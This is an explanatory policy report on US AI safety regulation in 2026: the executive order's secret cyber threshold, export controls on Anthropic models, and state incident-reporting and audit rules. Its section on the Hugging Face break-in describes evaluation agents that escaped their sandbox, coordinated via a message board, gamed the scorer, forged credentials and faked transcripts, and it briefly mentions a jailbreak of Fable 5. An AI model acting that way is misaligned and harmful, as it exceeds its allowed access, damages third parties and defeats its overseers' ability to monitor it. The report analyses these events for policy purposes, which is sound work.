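A less ambitious reform would keep the tests as they are but require enough detail for others to repeat them. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose this for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*. They argue that the most consequential claims in AI safety are often the hardest to check. For example, a company may report that a red team could not get dangerous help with weapons from its model, without publishing the method or the threshold.

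Under their proposal, authors would list every safety claim in a paper, its scope, and the materials a reader would need to evaluate it. Each claim would then fall into one of three tiers:

| Disclosure | What the authors provide | What the claim can support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public | Prompts, code, scoring rules and model version, with instructions for repeating the test | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
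| Controlled | Private access for a confidential panel or approved auditors, with a public summary | Strong but qualified conclusions |
| Restricted | A public explanation of why even confidential review is impossible | Background only |

A claim based on restricted evidence could not support the conclusion that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release. This answers the usual objection that publishing a weapons test would help people build weapons, because whoever wrote the test could keep it secret but would have to make a weaker claim about the model.

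The proposal would cover only papers submitted to the conference, but developers usually make their most important safety claims in system cards. A legislature could adapt the tiers for system cards. SB 53 does not require an independent expert to read a company's unredacted report or repeat the test.

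## What does the June 2026 executive order measure?

Executive Order 14409 calls for measuring only how well an AI model can hack. Both the test and the threshold are secret. A model that passes the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer may then choose to give the government early access. The order doesn't set a safety level that any model has to reach.

Section 3 of the White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, covers this program. President Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026, and gave three bodies 60 days, until August 1, to set the program up: the Treasury Department; the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's classified systems; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is unrelated to CAISI.

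### Section 3, step by step

1. Benchmark: The agencies develop a classified process for assessing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
2. Threshold: They determine how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA makes this determination after consulting other officials.
3. Designation: A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the designation.
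4. Access: The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. Partners: The developer and the government together choose trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The first two steps don't need a developer's consent, at least as the order is written. The other three form a voluntary framework, and the order sets no penalty for a developer that doesn't join.

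The wording is somewhat unclear about what the NSA director decides. The preceding sentence refers to determining "the threshold", so the director seems to set the number. Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, read the clause as letting the director decide which models are covered. The director may well do both in practice.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, not to the public, though people often describe it as a review before public release. If the government got a model on September 1, the partners could have it by October 1. The order sets no date for release to anyone else and doesn't define "trusted partner."

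An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), Trump rejected that draft over concerns that it would stifle innovation, and the venture capitalist David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, dropped his opposition once the period was cut to 30 days. The number therefore came from a political negotiation, and nobody seems to have based it on how long the tests take. Rosen and O'Brien's colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that broadly supports the order, warn that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the short time companies give them.

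Section 3 ends with the clause disclaiming any licensing requirement. The clause only prevents officials from reading "this section" as authority for mandatory licensing. Section 5 preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power over exports, which the department used ten days later.

### One danger and no pass mark

The order has few of the five elements of a measurable standard, at least in public:

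| Element | In Executive Order 14409 |
| --- | --- |
| Coverage | Models above a classified threshold, if the developer takes part |
| Quantity | "Advanced cyber capabilities", in an unknown unit |
| Procedure | Classified |
| Limit | None |
| Consequence | None that the order requires; the developer may offer early access |

Suppose the classified benchmark consists of 200 hacking tasks and the threshold for coverage is 120. Even a model that solves all 200 can go on sale once the 30 days are over. The developer doesn't have to reduce the model's hacking ability or add safeguards, and the government doesn't have to be satisfied. Rosen and O'Brien's colleagues asked for the final framework to include clear expectations about what companies do with the findings before they release a model, which would come closer to a limit.

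A high score also counts partly in a model's favor, because a model that is good at finding software flaws is useful to people who want to fix them. Section 2 of the order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The same section sets up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate the search for flaws. The threshold therefore identifies models worth handling carefully and sharing with defenders, but it doesn't measure whether a model is safe enough to release.

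Under the order's text, only hacking ability counts toward the designation. A model that is mediocre at hacking but very good at guiding someone through making a pathogen would fall below the threshold. CAISI looks at biological and chemical risks under its own voluntary agreements. The think tank's researchers want the designation to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, as well as models that speed up AI research. They also want the NSA to look at models that a company uses only internally, since the most capable models often start out that way and may never be released.

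### What is known of the framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its deadline and decided not to publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing for the document, says in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) that a White House official told Axios the administration wouldn't necessarily "broadcast" the framework to everyone just because it was unclassified.

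Most public information about the framework comes from people who attended a White House meeting with AI companies on August 4. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. During the 30-day review, the model is kept in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employee access. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single office in charge. They encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release instead of early versions.

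The limits on employees could matter a good deal. Nolan (2026) writes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the limits suggest a company couldn't freely use its own model while the government evaluates it. Earlier proposals mostly didn't cover internal use. If the reports are right, the limits are a real but temporary safeguard.

Axios and Nolan both report that the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". In September, another *Scoop* from Axios (2026) quoted a source who summed up the definition of "state-of-the-art" as the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

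"State-of-the-art" is usually a relative term, and a relative standard would cover different models than a fixed one. A model that solves 130 of the 200 imaginary tasks is state-of-the-art when the best rival solves 135. If the best models solve 190 a year later, a new model that solves 130 would be well behind, though it could do just as much damage to an unpatched hospital network. A fixed threshold of 120 would cover the new model, but a relative one probably wouldn't.

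The order describes the threshold as a result of the classified benchmark, so a secret score may define the reported words. If so, the companies are confused only because they haven't seen the score. Officials may instead be deciding case by case. The accounts of the meeting fit either explanation.

The exemption for open-weight models is clearer. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported it in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, and Axios adds that nothing in the framework restricts an open model after its release. American makers of open models therefore do not face the review, though Nolan notes that some of them worry customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Chinese open models, including those from DeepSeek and Alibaba, are exempt too. A voluntary scheme would have had little influence over them anyway. A source told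 Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which China doesn't care about.

The exemption is hard to defend as a measure of danger. If a closed model and an open one get the same score, the open one is more worrying, because users can remove its refusals and nobody can withdraw it. Officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models later, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

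### The seven-page document

In August, Protect Democracy asked four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework, the legal authority behind it, and the names of the companies taking part. It sued them on September 1. The administration reached an agreement with the nonprofit that month but then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

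The refusal came on October 30 with an index of what the government was withholding: 30 records, 60 pages in all. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes its contents:

- a seven-page document dated July 31, 2026, with the title "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models"
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security from May 24, which the government identified as the record on legal authority
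- 28 records, nearly all emails to AI companies, naming the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release

To withhold the framework, the government relied partly on the national security exemption, which protects properly classified information. This is hard to reconcile with the official's statement in August that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it since then, or its seven pages may include material from the secret benchmark. But the government also said it could not release any part of the document.

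It also claimed an exemption that covers presidential communications, legal advice and internal deliberations. The protection for deliberations is meant for drafts and advice, and generally doesn't cover a policy that an agency has adopted. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed a separate request, told Mitchell that final agency decisions like this one are "textbook public records". That argument looks good if the July 31 document is the final version, but the government could answer that the framework is still changing.

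The first email is from June 25, more than five weeks before the framework was finished. Even without the emails' contents, it appears that the government was already clearing partners for a model it now describes as covered.

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by November 6, and the framework was still unpublished then.

### Fable and Mythos

On June 12, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable is the version for the general public. According to Protect Democracy's filing, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export control office, gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply and had never before used this authority to control access to a model.

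凤凰网科技's *被切断AI模型访问，Anthropic客户起诉美国政府* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report, describes the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get the government's permission before exporting the models or giving any foreign national access to them, including people in the United States. According to Londoño's *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic found this so complicated to enforce that it shut the models down for everyone.

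Eastman (2026), in *U.S. Orders Anthropic to Disable Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*, quotes Anthropic as saying it understood that the government acted because it believed it knew a way of "jailbreaking" Fable 5. The jailbreak would help to find software flaws that Eastman describes as minor. The tip apparently came from another company. Anthropic maintained that it had tested the model with government officials, who had assured it the model was safe. According to Londoño, the government then based the controls on verbal evidence, with no report of an expert evaluation.

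The government lifted the controls on June 30 after 18 days, following private talks with Anthropic. It had already restored access to Mythos 5 for an undisclosed set of trusted partners. Fable became available again with new guardrails, and it now routes requests to weaker models more often.

The government published no test result for either decision. It probably could not have used the order's benchmark on June 12, because the agencies had until August to develop it.

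The benchmark might not have helped in any case, because Section 3 calls for measuring a model's capabilities, while the dispute over Fable was about whether its safeguards would hold. A capability test measures what a model can do with its safeguards off. Testing the safeguards requires a separate measurement of how many hours a skilled team needs to get around them. Since Anthropic brought Fable back with tighter safeguards, a safeguard test was probably more relevant. Someone could have published its result without publishing the jailbreak, for example as the hours a set number of testers worked before one succeeded.

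### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. At the government's request, it started with what the company described as "a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners" and told the government who they were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes both statements and a July 8 Axios report that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

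The delay lasted about 12 days. The government didn't say what had worried it about the model or what had changed by July 8, and it published no score. It also issued no public order this time, as Protect Democracy points out, so there is no order to check for a reason.

The public record does not show what government testers accomplished, if anything, in those 12 days. They may have found serious flaws that OpenAI then fixed, or used the model to patch important systems before attackers could use it. They may also have found nothing.

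OpenAI's own decision about Astra in August was easier to assess. The company's definition of "Critical" hacking ability is vague, but outsiders could read it and argue about whether OpenAI had applied it properly.

### Is this licensing?

Think tanks that rarely agree on regulation have made much the same complaint. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation was among the first. Its essay *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the limited GPT-5.6 release, described the program as a de facto licensing regime. The essay's main complaint was that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed". It said this was true even of the administration, because officials didn't seem to know what would make them comfortable with the release of a model as capable as Mythos.

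Londoño, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, concludes that the program may be worse than the Food and Drug Administration's approval process, which Cato also dislikes. The FDA's process has to rest on technical grounds tied to specific risks. A formal regime would also give public reasons and let companies appeal, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate privately.

Londoño also argues that companies that don't submit to the tests will probably face retaliation. The Fable episode fits this argument poorly because, by Anthropic's account, the company had cooperated with government testing and still had to take down its models. If so, other developers have less reason to volunteer, since taking part offers no protection.

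The left-leaning Center for American Progress concedes that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects that the president alone decides, in secret and without authority from Congress. It gives the hypothetical example of an administration that makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but leaves out the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence of anything like this, but outsiders couldn't rule it out because the partner list is secret. The center wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review.

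The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that is also critical of the administration, raised more practical questions in June. It doubted whether the agencies could do the work, since the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third. It also asked what would happen if the 30 days ran out before the tests were finished, or if the testers and the developer disagreed about a fix. Formally, the developer can release the model, but after what happened to Anthropic, few companies would feel free to do so.

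The word "licensing" fits some episodes better than others. It was nearly accurate on June 12, when Anthropic needed permission before it could give foreigners access. OpenAI had no such legal duty two weeks later. It agreed to a request, though it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Since August, companies have had a framework that they can decline in theory. The best evidence that they can also decline in practice would be a developer that did so and released its model without trouble. No such case is publicly known, but one would be hard to identify because the records are withheld.

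The stronger criticism is that developers need to know what is acceptable, whether the program is voluntary or compulsory. Theresa Payton, a former White House official, told Mitchell in August that no one had a good understanding of what would put a model "in the penalty box".

Critics also worry that too few people can see the framework. Officials showed it to a few large companies, which could comment on a draft but not photograph the final version, so even those companies work partly from memory. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that more than two dozen groups had asked the White House to publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that secrecy favors the biggest laboratories, because smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent from the preview. In October, *The Many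 Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers among the questions outsiders could not answer.

### The government's case

In the order, the administration argues that advanced AI creates new security risks but that heavy regulation would slow American companies down. A voluntary program lets officials see a dangerous model early without making every developer apply for permission. It can also start sooner than a formal rule with public comment, which might have taken a year or more, and hacking ability was improving much faster than that.

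Early access helps defenders even without a published standard, and this is probably the best argument for the 30 days. Suppose a new model can find 500 serious flaws in software that hospitals and banks run. If the public gets the model on the first day, attackers and defenders start looking at the same time. But if defenders get it a month earlier and patch 400 of the flaws, attackers have only 100 left to exploit.

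Supporters of secrecy have cited national security and the fact that the document is still changing, according to Mitchell. In the lawsuit, the government added that the lists of trusted partners come from companies' confidential customer lists.

The case for keeping the benchmark itself secret is strong. Secrecy makes it harder to train a model for the tasks or aim for a score just under the threshold. The tasks might include real flaws that nobody has patched yet, so publishing them would show attackers what to exploit. A foreign intelligence service could also learn from the tests which attacks the United States fears most and which it hasn't thought of.

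These arguments apply much less to the rest of the program. An adversary gains little from knowing how a developer requests a review, which office decides, or how a company can dispute the result. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but there is "no good reason to hide how the program works".

The threshold falls somewhere in between. Knowing that it was, for example, 120 tasks out of 200 would help a developer stay just below it only if the developer could also predict its model's score on tasks it had never seen. Officials could keep the number secret and publish a description in words, such as that a covered model can break into a well-defended network without human help. Similarly, CAISI already publishes PortBench scores but not the tasks.

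### Can a secret threshold guide a developer?

A secret threshold can guide a developer if the government shares it with the developer. Nuclear plants have a similar arrangement. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes a general description of the attackers a plant must be able to repel, keeps the details from the public, and gives them to the plants' operators. It then stages mock attacks to test whether the guards can repel them.

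The order would allow something similar, since officials can share assessments "as appropriate" and developers can ask whether a model is covered. A developer would learn very little from being told only that its model is covered. If it also learned, for example, that the model scored 121 against a threshold of 120, it would know that the result was close and could plan for its next model to be covered. If it learned which kinds of attack the model did best at, it could build safeguards against those.

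A developer would still get this information late. Any capability test has to wait for a model, but secrecy lengthens the delay because the developer can't run the government's test on early versions to see how close they are to the threshold. Officials have asked for models that are nearly ready for release, so a company may learn that its model is covered only after making commitments to customers.

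The threshold determines which models the government wants to see. It doesn't tell developers what result would make officials comfortable with a release, which is more important, and nothing public suggests that officials have settled on one. Declassifying the benchmark wouldn't solve this, because someone would first have to decide how much hacking ability is too much, or how well the safeguards must hold, and write it down.

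### Could anyone challenge it in court?

A company that thought the NSA had scored its model wrongly would struggle to challenge the designation in court, even if it lost customers because of the label. Courts generally review government decisions that have legal consequences, and a designation under a voluntary framework has none. The developer can ignore it, at least formally. The order also includes the usual clause that it creates no rights enforceable against the government.

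If the program were compulsory, it could be challenged in court. Just Security notes that the order invokes no statute and expects that judges would quickly block a mandatory permit system without one. Keeping the program voluntary avoids that risk for the government, but it also leaves companies with less to challenge. For example, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6, so it had no order to contest.

Export controls, by contrast, bind companies. Legion LegalTech, an American firm with developers in Canada, sued on June 23 over the controls on Anthropic's models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). The company said the harm to its business was immediate and irreparable. The government lifted the controls a week later, which left much less for a judge to decide.

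A suit like that would also be harder to win because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the usual basis for such controls, exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary law on court review of federal agencies' decisions. A challenger could still argue that the government had violated the Constitution or gone beyond what the statute allows. But a company objecting to a bad test would want to argue that officials had misjudged the evidence, and that would be much harder.

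Courts sometimes rule against the government on national security. According to the Brennan Center, a federal judge concluded that the Defense Department committed an unconstitutional abuse of power when it labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on military uses of Claude. But that case was about the government's treatment of a company. In a dispute about a classified score, the judge could examine the evidence privately, while the developer might have to argue that its model was below the threshold without seeing the test or the score.

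## When must a developer report a safety incident?

In California, a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. The duty applies to every frontier developer, including those with less than $500 million in revenue. It is the closest thing to a measurable duty in the state laws, because an official who knows the dates of discovery and reporting can count the days between them. It is much harder to tell whether an event counts as a critical safety incident.

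### Four kinds of incident

AGORA's copy of SB 53 lists four kinds:

| What happens | Harm needed before the company must report |
| --- | --- |
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without permission | A death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes true | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model | A death or bodily injury |
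| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | None |

The last kind excludes deception during a test designed to produce it.

A developer must report stolen weights or loss of control if the incident injures even one person. If nobody is hurt, the developer does not have to report a theft under this rule, even if spies copied the weights of the most capable American model. An analysis by the California Legislature shows that the injury requirement was deliberate, since late amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The requirement makes little sense for theft, because any injury might come months later, when it would be hard to trace to the stolen model and too late for a warning to help.

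*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that theft and loss of control should be reportable even if they cause no harm. It also notes that New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents the same way, so the gap exists in all three states.

SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control", so the term could cover an agent that keeps running for ten seconds after being told to stop, or only more serious cases, such as an agent that copies itself to a third party's server.

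The definition covers unreleased models, because it applies to any frontier model and the reporting form must include whether the incident involved internal use. It might not cover an incident early in a training run, because the law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with enough compute.

### Three states, two deadlines

New York and Illinois will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident once the states' laws take effect in January 2027 (Zhang and colleagues for New York; Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* for Illinois). Developers will report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services in New York, and to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general in Illinois.

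In Illinois, the 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, and the law doesn't define discovery. Suppose a monitoring system raises an alert on March 1, engineers have good evidence of an incident on March 4, and the company's lawyers confirm it on March 20. The Illinois report is due on March 7. The California report could be due on March 16, March 19 or April 4, depending on which event counts as discovery.

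If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, a developer in California has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Read literally, this rule doesn't cover a theft of model weights that has not yet injured anyone, because such a theft is not a critical safety incident.

Zhang and colleagues report that the European Union's voluntary code for AI developers instead sets deadlines by the type of harm, allowing two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches. A developer may therefore have to report a breach even if no one is injured.

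A California report needs only the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A company could fit this into one paragraph. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would still not know, including how long the company took to notice the incident, whether it had seen similar behavior before, and when it plans to restart the model.

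### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, during an internal test of their hacking ability. In the test, called ExploitGym, a model must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a secret code called a flag. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking. It ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no internet access.

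Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with each other.

OpenAI let two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research investigate the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how it developed. On July 8, an agent with an impossible task began leaving messages on an internal server that the agents used to download software. About 1,200 agents found this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it.

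Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the automated scorer would also check how they got each flag, so they looked for ways to fool it. On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, and others hoped that records of earlier ExploitGym runs stored there would show how the scorer worked. By the afternoon of July 11, agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 joined the attack in all.

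The agents gained nothing by it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how they had obtained the flags.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on July 19, after the agents had turned to OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI connected the two events on July 20, notified Hugging Face, and announced its involvement on July 21.

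### Did OpenAI have to report it?

Three of the four kinds of incident are easy to rule out because no injuries were reported and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. An OpenAI representative declined to tell California legislators whether the company considered the event a loss of control, but without an injury, the answer would not have changed whether the company had to report it.

The remaining question is whether the agents used deception. In July, Arnold and Llerena doubted that the break-in met every part of the definition, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The investigators partly answered this in August, when they reported that at least 20% of the agents in their dataset showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, the records of what they had done. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had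 successfully faked part of the record, though only in small tests.

The deception must also be against the developer, to subvert its controls or monitoring. When the investigators saw agents reason about faking transcripts, the aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. The scorer was OpenAI's, and its staff would have relied on the same transcripts to find out what had happened, though OpenAI could argue that a scorer grades a test and doesn't monitor anything. OpenAI's own timeline includes a simpler example. On July 13, agents stole a signing key and forged administrator credentials for the internal software server. Forging credentials seems a fairly clear case of using deception to get past a control.

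California's AI law excludes only tests designed to elicit deception against the developer. ExploitGym, the evaluation OpenAI was running, tests whether a model can hack an assigned target, so the exclusion does not cover it, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that it expressly does. Arnold and Llerena also think the incident arguably falls outside the exclusion.

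The remaining condition is that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest to satisfy because the harm was far below the scale the law considers catastrophic. But the law lists cyberattacks without human oversight and evasion of the developer's control among the ways a model can cause a catastrophe, and the agents did both. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It later found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT, which suggests that the public product poses a smaller risk.

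"Increased" also implies a baseline, but nobody had an agreed estimate of the chance of a catastrophe before July. The reporting duty therefore has an exact deadline but depends on a risk that nobody can measure well. The evidence of deception is now stronger than it looked in July, and a cautious company would probably have filed a report, though a reasonable official could still decide that the law didn't require one.

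### What the state decided

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told legislators on August 10 that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), does not explain which part of the definition the incident failed to meet. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, then listed the tests as she understood them: computing power, spending, 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Her committee's background paper for the hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), likewise described only incidents with deaths, injuries or more than $1 billion in damage.

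Both left out deception, the only kind of incident that doesn't require an injury. Cal OES may have considered deception privately, but if so, it did this without the investigators' published findings on faked transcripts, which came out 16 days after the hearing.

Snow described the companies' disclosures as voluntary. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but the article doesn't name the agencies. When Bauer-Kahan asked whether the state's reporting portal had received anything, Snow said Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic but gave no number.

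If the incident had been reportable, counting from July 20 would have made the report due on August 4. The count could have started earlier for part of the incident, because OpenAI acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. It also acknowledges that the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know about the board. The law doesn't specify whose knowledge counts as the company's. If only senior staff can "discover" an incident, a company with poor internal communication gets more time to report.

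After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organizations' systems. One of the models was not a frontier model, and SB 53 encourages but does not require reports about such models. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover breaches involving Meta's systems or a May incident in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website. Mission Local also reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack.

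A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to require a report every time an AI company has a cybersecurity problem. That aim is fair, because trivial reports could overwhelm a small agency. But under the current definition, a company must judge the risk before it has to tell anyone, even though the main reason for a report is to let officials help judge that risk. Arnold and Llerena suggest a short notice first and a fuller report once the company has the problem under control. They would base the duty to report on whether an event was unexpected, revealed advanced AI abilities in areas like hacking and biology, or exposed a failure of safety or security.

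### OpenAI's proposed change

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation. According to The Next Web, the proposal would require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

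The word "could" would make an incident reportable even if nobody had been injured. The Hugging Face break-in would clearly qualify. The agents' attack on OpenAI's own research systems would not qualify under that definition, because no third party was involved. A state that wants early warning should probably want to hear about both, since a model that can take over its developer's systems may also be able to switch off the monitoring.

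Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had criticized OpenAI's conduct during the original debate over SB 53, welcomed OpenAI's request. According to The Next Web, Calvin wrote that policymakers are still getting used to the idea that an unreleased model can do harm, so it helped to hear it from OpenAI. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the cost of monitoring could create a "moat" against smaller competitors, though he added that the protections might be necessary anyway. Limiting the new duty to large frontier developers would address much of his objection.

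The legislature does not appear to have acted on the request, which came in the last days of the session. In September, Mission Local still described the law's limits as unchanged. On September 4, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, joined legislators from New York and Illinois in asking companies for a voluntary safety pact (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026).

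### Can the state calculate an incident rate?

From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report with anonymized, combined information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Illinois's yearly reports start in 2029. These could eventually show whether incidents are becoming more common, but an incident rate needs two numbers:

incident rate = number of incidents / amount of use

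The laws require developers to report incidents, but not the number of tasks their AI agents perform. Suppose California counts four incidents in one year and eight in the next, while the number of tasks grows from one billion to ten billion. Incidents have doubled, but the rate has fallen from 4 per billion tasks to 0.8. A report without the number of tasks would show only that incidents doubled.

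The first incident count may well be zero, since the state decided that even the Hugging Face break-in didn't qualify. Zero would be weak evidence of safety. If incidents happen at random and companies report all of them, a year with none is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true average of up to about three a year. Companies may also miss incidents or decide that they don't qualify. With so few frontier developers, Cal OES may have to leave out most of the useful detail to keep a company anonymous.

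The confidential summaries of risk from internal use could supply some of this information. Snow told the hearing that they would help the state's cybersecurity center spot patterns of risk that attackers might exploit. But the law doesn't require companies to count anything in them or to use common categories. It lets officials share incident reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing because the summaries are among the most likely places for national security information to appear.

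Anthropic's review of its own tests is an example of what better data might look like. The company searched about 141,000 test logs and found three break-ins, or about one per 47,000 logs. But the break-ins happened in tests that someone had mistakenly left connected to the internet, so the rate among connected tests could be far higher.

METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, according to The Decoder. If the logs also recorded how many tests each company ran, and under what conditions, a state could calculate an incident rate without waiting for injuries. Some bills in Congress would require reports of near misses, which would at least provide more incidents to count.

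## Who checks compliance, and what are the penalties?

California relies mainly on its attorney general, who can sue a large frontier developer for breaking its own safety framework, but SB 53 doesn't require anyone outside the company to check whether it has. New York's law will work in much the same way from January 2027. Illinois will require a yearly outside audit from 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as part of a broader shift from self-reporting to independent verification.

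### The Illinois audit

The enacted Illinois law requires a large frontier developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with Section 10. The duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The law sets no deadline for finishing an audit. A developer that hired its first auditor in December 2028 would seem to comply, so the first public reports may not appear until 2029.

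Section 10 contains the rules on safety frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of risk from internal use, redactions and misleading statements. The duty to report incidents is in Section 15, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether a company reported an incident on time. This may still come up in the audit, because the framework has to describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents.

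The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who know the technical side of frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring specialists. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result.

These independence rules are looser than the ones for auditors of listed companies. Federal law bars those auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and requires the lead partner to rotate off the audit after five years. The Illinois act has no rotation rule and doesn't specify whether a consulting contract counts as a financial interest. The developer picks the auditor each year, so it can replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one.

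The act gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on site, and may forbid notes and copies. The act mentions only materials, so it is unclear whether an auditor could insist on running its own tests on a model.

The auditor then writes a report that covers:

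- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for better compliance
- the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the rules
- the audit's method, the kind of information the auditor reviewed, the people involved and their conflicts of interest

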